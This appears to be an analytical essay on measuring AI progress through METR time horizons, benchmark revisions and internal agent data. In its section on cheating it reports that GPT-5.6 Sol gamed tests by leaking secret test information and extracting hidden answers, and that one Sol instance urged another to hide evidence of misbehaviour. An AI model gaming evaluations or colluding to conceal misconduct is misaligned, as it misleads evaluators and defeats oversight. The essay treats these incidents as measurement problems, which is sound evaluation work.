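In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its software had penalised steep success curves, which made weak models' horizons too short and strong models' too long. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Since the mistake had steepened the trend, the doubling times published in January are probably slightly too short.

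METR then examined what else could change the results, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 model that was then at the top of its chart with a horizon of 12 hours. In one experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, and its horizon fell to 9 hours even though the results were strictly better. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the standard formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point further out. Perfect scores on short tasks allow a steeper curve, which shortens the horizon.

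METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the success curve, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 among the reasonable ones. Leaving out the public tasks, whose solutions anyone can find, cut the horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on these tasks could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and most of the drop came from a few research-engineering problems on which the model did unusually well. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), a post about the old suite, had already objected that only 14 tasks fell in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon noticeably.

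Errors in the human times can make the newest models' horizons look too long. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are therefore more likely to be overestimates, just as the top scorers in an exam probably had some luck. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction shortens the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40% but barely changes those of models before Opus 4.5. METR is very unsure of the size of the reduction and can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

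Most of these corrections shorten the newest horizons, which would flatten the recent part of the trend, but they are small compared with the growth. A 40% cut is about three-quarters of a doubling, or 14 weeks of progress if horizons double every 131 days. METR finds that reasonable alternatives mostly fall within its intervals, and it still regards task selection as the largest source of uncertainty.

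### A straight line or a curve

All these estimates assume exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an item-response model to METR's data with four different shapes for how ability changes over time. If ability rises linearly, horizons grow exponentially, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), in line with METR's figure. Two other shapes accelerate, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The fourth levels off at a ceiling.

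All four fitted the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts were far apart:

| Shape | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, accelerating | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The month here is probably a calendar month of about 730 hours, since at this rate AI would reach a working month of 167 hours about nine months sooner. Moss includes a horizon of 125 years because one set of AI forecasts uses it as the point at which AI could take over coding.

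A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that exponential growth or something slightly faster would probably fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and found that the comparison hardly changed, although adding them produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

The shape of the trend matters much more for forecasts several years ahead than for forecasts of six months or a year. METR gives the example of a model by the AI Futures forecasting group, in which one setting controls how quickly successive doublings get easier. Changing that setting can move the forecast arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and METR says there is little data on what its value should be.

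Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early part of a data series, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. It did this for four measures of capability: its own index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning code.

On the first three, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Their line starts with a jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the other. This gives some justification for starting a trend in 2024, but several accelerating curves fit almost as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise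 growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Their agreement is good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but not in work that is harder to check.

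Epoch AI and Moss can both be right, because the break that Moss found comes roughly where the main data for the four-curve comparison begin. That comparison therefore mostly covers growth after the break. Progress probably changed pace in 2024, but the data don't yet show whether the new trend is straight or still bending upward.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The reasoning-model break was a change in how developers train AI. In 2026 METR investigated whether a second acceleration had begun at Anthropic, this time because AI was doing part of the research. It worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and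 the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. The earlier rate was already fast by historical standards, since that period includes the first reasoning models. The rate is a slope on a scale where time horizons grow exponentially, so if the same change applied to time horizons, their doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 65, and yearly growth would rise from 6.9-fold to nearly 48-fold.

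The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the 95% interval alone understates the uncertainty.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In either case, a government shouldn't assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

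METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

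Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, for fear that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted in the published text.

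A redacted assessment by an independent group is still better evidence than a company's own statement. METR's staff saw the scores of unreleased models, which no outside tester could have measured. But their headline figure depends partly on their judgement of material that nobody else can examine, and a second group with the same access might well have estimated 1.5.

### A jump or a steeper line

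A sudden jump in capability can look like a lasting change in the rate of progress. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that result, cites leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models. If its size explains the result, the faster pace may be temporary, and later models may improve more slowly, though possibly still faster than models did before Mythos.

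Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 index points a year, and then gain 30 points in the next 12 months. At least three histories fit that total:

| What changed | One-off jump | Yearly gain apart from the jump | Total after 12 months | Total after 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The slope doubled | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A jump and a milder change of slope | 6 | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Only a jump | 15 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

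The evidence is against a single jump being the only change in Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change. But the unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

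The middle row is harder to dismiss. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used one of Anthropic's models to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the points quite well. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to start using the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that the pace is now about double the old rate, but was closer to 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026.

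METR's finding about training compute may refer only to the slope, as dprkay points out, in which case a larger model could still explain the jump. The compute figures that might resolve this are not public.

Slopes of 1.6 and 2 are both well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so both readings indicate that Anthropic has sped up. In the example, they differ by only six points after two years, and errors of a few points in individual scores could easily hide that difference.

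## Keeping a series comparable as tests are outgrown, revised or gamed

A six-point gap between two trend lines is meaningful only if the test has stayed the same, and no test does over several years. Models outgrow it, models pass by cheating, or testers replace some of the tasks. Any of these can change the slope of a trend line even when AI keeps improving at the same rate.

### Running out of hard tasks

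*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that models improve too quickly to spend long in the middle of a test's scale, where scores can distinguish them. On METR's tasks, the success rate at a given task length rises from 10% to 90% as models' time horizons double about seven times. If horizons double every four months, that takes around two and a half years.

As models saturate a test, a percentage score flattens near 100%. A time horizon has no maximum, because METR estimates it from a fitted curve, so it becomes erratic instead and its confidence interval stretches upwards.

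| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated task suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. The upper end of the scale depends heavily on the five it never solved.

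METR gets its intervals by redrawing tasks at random. If it redraws 19 tasks from these 19, with repeats allowed, the draw will contain an average of five that the model never solved, but the number will vary from two to nine in 96% of draws. The model looks far stronger in a draw with two unsolved tasks than in one with nine.

METR added a notice about horizons above 16 hours to its chart in May 2026, just over three months after releasing the current version of the suite, which had about twice as many long tasks as the previous version. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, so the suite had room for less than one doubling above 16 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian's October paper, the chart ended with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on the day of the notice. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models still without a horizon in August. Anyone relying on the chart therefore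 had no new data for months while frontier capabilities kept advancing.

A saturated test can still set a lower bound. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After seeing the results for Opus 4.6, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by then. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Projects like these show that models have passed the top of a test, but a few examples aren't enough to calculate a rate.

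SWE-bench Verified is the public programming test on which DeepSeek V4 looked only 7 points behind GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the test cases OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

These two faults push scores in opposite directions. Suppose the scoring program wrongly rejects correct solutions on 10% of the tasks. A perfect model that has never seen the problems gets 90%. A weaker model that remembers the published fixes can also pass the faulty tasks and score above 90%. Above that level, a rising score is mostly evidence of memory, though on a chart it looks like ordinary slow progress near the top. Retiring the test was reasonable, but it makes trends harder to track, because once developers stop reporting scores on an old test, there are no new model results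 to connect it to the next one.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR tried to place OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its scale and got three very different results. It detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold (METR, 2026). In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

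| How METR scores the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, the choice of scoring rule can shift the result by about 20 months of progress. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

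A little cheating can produce a gap like this. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count the cheating runs as failures, 50% if they leave them out and 70% if they count them as successes. With the usual slope of METR's curves, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% multiplies the horizon by seven.

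Excluding the cheating runs is probably the worst of the three options for tracking a trend. A model is likely to cheat most on tasks it can't solve honestly, so the remaining runs come disproportionately from tasks that suit it. For Sol, this rule left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure gives something closer to a lower bound, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly.

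The usual rule of counting cheating as failure can still distort a trend. The doubling time stays about right if the share of cheating is constant, but if newer models cheat more, their measured horizons fall further below what they could do, and progress seems to slow. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) points out that, under this rule, Sol, a June model, came out roughly level with Opus 4.6, from February, and behind Mythos Preview. Counting the cheating as success would have shown an enormous leap.

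METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That was sensible for judging Sol's risk, but it means that METR's conclusion is not independent evidence that the trend continued. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

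The obvious remedy for cheating is to close loopholes in the tasks and tell models more clearly what they may not do. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat. Evaluators who change the wording should therefore retest some older models, as they should when they change the scaffold.

Testers' ability to detect cheating can also change over time. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, and METR saw the model reasoning about the test environment. In one incident OpenAI reported, a Sol instance tried to get another to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If testers catch the next generation of models cheating half as often, those models may be more honest or better at hiding it. Publishing the cheating rate and all three horizons for each model would at least let readers see when the rate starts to matter.

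### Linking an old version to a new one

When testers revise a suite, they need to place results from the old and new versions on a common scale. This is called linking. The simplest method is to run the same models on both versions and fit a line:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time alone. If b is above 1, the new version spreads the models further apart, and the doubling time shrinks:

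new doubling time = old doubling time ÷ b

Costa fitted this line to seven models whose horizons had been measured on both the first version of METR's suite and version 1.1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Two models whose horizons differed 16-fold on the old version would differ about 28-fold on the new one. Dividing METR's old doubling time of 165 days by this slope gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found in January. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore came from the switch to version 1.1.

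Seven models are a weak basis for a link, even though leaving out any one of them keeps the slope between 1.13 and 1.28. METR's January comparison also lists seven models with both figures, presumably the same ones, and they fall into two clusters. Two versions of GPT-4 have horizons under ten minutes, and the other five models have horizons between about one and five hours. The slope depends mostly on the difference between these clusters, and the lower cluster is in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found METR's horizons least trustworthy.

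Costa calculates that seven models give an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if the slope is off by about 25%. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. A 10% distortion would matter to a minister because it would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 150 and raise yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 5.4-fold. But METR had only ever measured 33 models on the old version. It reran 14, so its data could probably support a better link than Costa's sample does, though not one precise enough to detect a 10% distortion.

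Testers can link two versions of a test using fewer models if those models span the whole range of ability. They can also link the versions through shared tasks. METR carried 155 tasks into version 1.1 and rewrote the definitions of 40, leaving about 115 with the same definitions as before. An item-response model fitted to both versions could use those tasks to put them on the same scale, without dozens of old models.

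A revision is harder to interpret when several things change at once. METR switched testing software at the same time as it changed the tasks, and it could isolate the software's effect only because it ran the same tasks with both the old and new software. The switch made almost no difference on the new task suite. On the old suite, time horizons measured with the new software ranged from 35% shorter for GPT-4o to 34% longer for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that variation is noise between runs, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old software.

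Testers may also revise their estimates of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in those times. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28–47%, and a large systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A bias that grows with task length might be an exception. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the public data can't show whether that happened.

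A revision can also drop models that users of the series still need. METR had placed several open-weight models on its old scale, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In Costa's record, which ends on 12 August 2026, none of the 35 open-weight models has a horizon on the current version. A government therefore could not have measured the open-weight lag on METR's current scale.

Most of the evidence also comes from one programme. Costa's audit collected 71 quantitative events, such as benchmark results and field experiments, and METR's current series supplied 52 of them, or 73%. The audit includes at least 16 sources, but they are as concentrated as 1.85 sources of equal size would be (the inverse of the sum of their squared shares). It covers 62 selected models, so the exact share could differ in a fuller record. The 52 results aren't independent, because they share tasks and software,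 and a single mistake, like the one METR corrected in March, can affect them all. The remedy is a second long series from another organisation. Costa doesn't blame METR for the concentration, and says the audit was possible only because METR documents its changes so well.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published new results and a longer suite, which includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on public models' abilities in work that matters for AI research. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

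In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays figures from the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with eightfold for the four-month doubling time that people usually quoted before.

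That difference of about 12 days in the doubling time is not evidence of acceleration on its own, because the January revision had moved the doubling time by 34 days with mostly the same models. The update does support the claim that progress on checkable tasks had not slowed by November, even though the chart had gone months without new points.

METR also tried two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

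Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, where a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably somewhat lower than what METR's staff would actually use. Two verbal ratings can't give a growth rate, because the size of the gap between them is unknown.

The gap exists partly because developers can't easily use trial-and-error training for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to show. A suite made only of checkable tasks therefore covers the work that improves fastest and becomes a worse guide to the rest over time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims of rapid progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

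Judgement tasks are difficult to turn into a series. The suite has only a few of them, and Faisal reports that Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, called them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". People have to grade the results, and graders may become stricter as they see better work. Testers could check for this by mixing last year's submissions with this year's and not telling graders which is which. Costa also points to item-response models that separate how severe a grader is from how good the work is.

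Even for checkable tasks, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because measuring them is expensive. Suppose specialists earn $100 an hour and testers want four full attempts at each of 30 tasks. Timing people would cost $12,000 for one-hour tasks and $480,000 for 40-hour tasks. Many attempts at long tasks also fail. If testers keep adding tasks as long as the latest horizon, the cost of timing people grows as fast as the horizon, or about tenfold a year. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same problem with whole benchmarks. Many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had cost about $100,000.

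METR has added an index (MCI) alongside the time horizons. The usual kind of capability index doesn't need a human completion time for every task, so it can be continued when timing people is too expensive.

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes recording several attributes of each task instead of relying on the time a person takes to do it. Its preferred addition is the combined cost of a person and an AI completing the task together. A project that would take a specialist a month alone might take a few days with AI help, which would be short enough for testers to measure. But this cost falls whenever the AI improves, so testers would have to have people use the same AI each year to keep the results comparable.

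Nguyen and Fithian offer a check that takes less work when a suite adds longer tasks. Testers can repeat the plot of difficulty against human time, which revealed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, to see whether the longer tasks contain another flat stretch.

### Working rules for a long series

Testers should start a new version of a test before models outgrow the old one. A reasonable minimum is to start when the best model's time horizon is two doublings below the point where the old version becomes unreliable. At the current pace, that leaves about seven months to run both versions on the same models. For a suite that becomes unreliable at 16 hours, the overlap should begin when the best model reaches four hours. Opus 4.5 had passed that point in November 2025, a year before METR's longer suite appeared.

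Testers also need anchor models, which they keep and rerun on every version of a test. METR couldn't rerun some old models because developers had withdrawn them, and others would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Open-weight models make good anchors because testers can store the weights and run the same model years later. Government testers could also ask developers for lasting access to a few closed models when they negotiate testing agreements. A dozen anchors spread evenly from weak to strong would probably be more useful than twenty near the frontier.

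Every model in the series should get the same budget of tokens, time and attempts. If testers double the budget with each generation, some of the measured progress comes only from the larger budget. Since a fixed budget can understate the abilities of models that make good use of long runs, the best solution is to report two results, one at the fixed budget for the trend and one at a generous budget to show what the newest model can do.

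Finally, testers should publish a dated log of every change, including changes to how they score cheating. METR keeps such a log and provides the data for both earlier versions of its suite. In the entry for 3 March 2026, METR reports correcting a mistake that affected its measurements, but doesn't state how much each horizon changed. An official who had quoted one of those horizons in February would need the old and new values side by side.

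## Checking test trends against real work

Even a test series that stays consistent for years can mislead ministers, because most of its tasks are tidy ones that a computer can mark, and ministers want to know what AI does in offices and laboratories. If real work is harder than the tests, the results overstate how capable AI is, and if performance on real work also rises more slowly than test performance, they overstate how fast AI is improving.

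Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 128 minutes on automatic tests, with the usual slope of METR's curves, and a manager would accept 60% of the solutions that pass, however long the task. For the manager to accept half of the model's work, the model has to pass the tests 83% of the time, which it does on tasks of about 20 minutes. The test horizon is therefore more than six times as long as the horizon for work the manager would accept. If the acceptance rate stays at 60%, both horizons have the same doubling time. If it rises to 75%, the gap shrinks to a factor of about two, and AI is improving faster at real work than on the tests.

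### Code that passes and code that people accept

In a follow-up to the original time-horizon study, METR found that AI agents' performance "drops substantially" when people score the work as a whole instead of leaving the scoring to a program. In March 2026, METR reported that the people who maintain open-source projects would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems. Passing the tests shows that the code does what they require, but maintainers also have to read it, fit it in with the rest of the project and repair it later.

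These findings concern the level. To learn about the slope, METR would need maintainers to judge several generations of models by the same standard.

The slope may also be misleading, since the checkable work in test suites is also the work that improves fastest. In a January 2026 note, METR points out that to build a test that doesn't overstate real performance at all, it would have to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, suggests that the 2024 speed-up in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons may be a shared artefact of measurement. Two measures that speed up at the same time only weakly confirm each other if both consist largely of work that developers train for. In the judgement tasks in METR's November update, its staff found none of the AI-designed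 evaluations useful, which also suggests that some abilities are well behind.

The level of AI performance looks higher in office work. Workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues thought a manager would accept 60% of the AI results without edits. That figure pools 41 old and new models, so the best ones presumably did better. Asking workers whether a manager would accept the results is an improvement on automatic marking, but they were rating sample tasks, and nobody had to rely on the results. A labour ministry could ask workers the same question about each new generation of models and track the answers by job family.

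### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomised trial measures AI's effect on real work more directly than a test trend does. Researchers take tasks that developers already planned to do, randomly allow or forbid AI on each one, and compare how long the tasks take. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in 2025 and found that AI slowed them down. The best models of early 2025 already had time horizons of about an hour, so a legislator who had seen only the chart would probably have expected AI to speed the developers up.

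By February 2026, METR had reported that newer models seemed to speed developers up materially rather than slow them down, but also that its trial design had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do the work without it.

Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 40 of the 50 tasks where AI helps, the saving measured in the trial is about 8%.

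Many developers also now run several agents at once, which distorts any measure based on time per task. A developer who finishes three one-hour tasks in 90 minutes by running them in parallel has doubled their output, but timing each task separately would make it look as if each took 50% longer.

Models got better at tests and then became useful to skilled developers, so the results of both trials are consistent with the direction of the test trend. The trials don't provide a usable growth rate. The follow-up probably underestimates the speed-up, and developers willing to work without AI will be harder to find as it improves.

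### OpenAI's record of its own agents

The best data on the slope come from OpenAI, whose researchers give coding agents real work all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described this work in September, and a second report with the same main title followed on 18 November. The table uses the November figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

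| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

On METR's curves, each doubling of the time horizon adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of success at a fixed task length. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 to 4.3 months, seven months should add between 1.0 and 1.2. OpenAI's agents gained about that much on real research tasks. So the test trend would have predicted the improvement well, but someone who took the test horizons literally would have expected far higher success rates.

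OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't isolate capability. Such a change could have a large effect because success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, moving ten tasks in every hundred from the harder kind to the easier one would raise the average success rate by more than five points. Explaining the whole rise from 23% to 46% would require moving 43 in every hundred. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in monitoring, but also that researchers were delegating higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Better agents probably account for most of the rise.

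The marking is also uncertain. In September OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out the tasks it couldn't classify. If the classifier marks 30 out of 100 tasks as successes, 35 as failures and 35 as unclear, the reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 30% to 65%. The unclear tasks probably have a lower success rate than average, since success is easiest to recognise on well-defined tasks.

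Human help also makes a big difference. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean a rate of more than 70% with help. This is how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, even though its agents failed at most half-day tasks when left alone.

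### Naam's argument

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the famous charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compares those with the lengths of the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October.

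At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's when Naam matches the models. For the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours for the whole frontier on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

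Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in the scenario or the converted trend. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who didn't have this data when they built their models, but thinks they should now update their forecasts.

Naam lists three objections from critics in an addendum. One is that the index may be the wrong measure, which is a reasonable objection to the 133-fold figure from the frontier comparison. METR's 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours. The figure reported from METR's own November tests was about a working week. But using that figure instead still leaves a large gap. If a working week is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

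Other critics say that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has published much less, and the redactions in METR's assessment prevent outsiders from checking. Naam calls this irresponsible. But even if Anthropic is ahead, that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their test scores suggest. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the fastest recent rate, and Anthropic isn't that far ahead on any public test.

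The objection about impossible tasks is better. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent to do something impossible. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80%. A curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. If a fifth of the tasks in each band were impossible, leaving them out would raise the horizon to about 44 minutes. That would explain a factor of almost three, which is substantial but far less than 33.

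### Whose twelve minutes?

A more important difference is whose time the two horizons measure. METR times people who are new to a project. OpenAI estimates human effort, and if its estimates assume someone who already knows its code, they will be much shorter than METR's times for the same tasks. In a small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes would take a METR contractor about 1 to 3.5 hours, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to roughly 2- to 7-fold.

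The comparison is too small to establish a conversion rate, but it shows that the ratio of 33 doesn't measure how far the tests exaggerate. Part of the ratio comes from the choice of person, part from impossible requests, and part from real difficulties, such as vague instructions and large codebases, that METR's tasks mostly lack.

Horizons of around ten minutes are a poor basis for ratios because they fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's tasks have a similar flat stretch, a slightly better agent could have an internal horizon of 25 minutes instead of 12, which would halve Naam's ratio.

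An unaided 80% horizon is also a poor measure of how useful agents are. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher surveyed said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. People wouldn't value a tool that highly if it could only do 12-minute jobs. Researchers can use agents for longer work because they check the output, correct it and send it back.

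### The level and the slope

The evidence supports Naam on the level of AI capability. People reject code that passes tests, and OpenAI's agents fail most half-day tasks when left alone, even though time horizons measured on tests run to days. Reading "a working week" on METR's chart to mean that AI can take over a week of a researcher's job is a serious mistake. METR has always warned against this reading, but the chart's popularity has made the warning easy to miss.

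The case on the slope is much weaker. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two bands, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The same agents improved quickly or slowly depending on the row. They gained slightly more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length and slows growth in the 80% horizon. Naam compares horizons at 80%, where the gap has widened. At METR's doubling times, the 50% horizon would grow 3.1-fold to 3.9-fold over the seven months, not far above the 2.6-fold growth inside OpenAI.

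The 80% row is also imprecise. It lies far below the two-hour tasks that the calculation starts from, and rounding in the published percentages alone could put the March figure anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure anywhere from 13 to 21. Rounding hardly changes the 50% row. Still, Naam is right to care about the 80% figure for a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised, because it needs high reliability.

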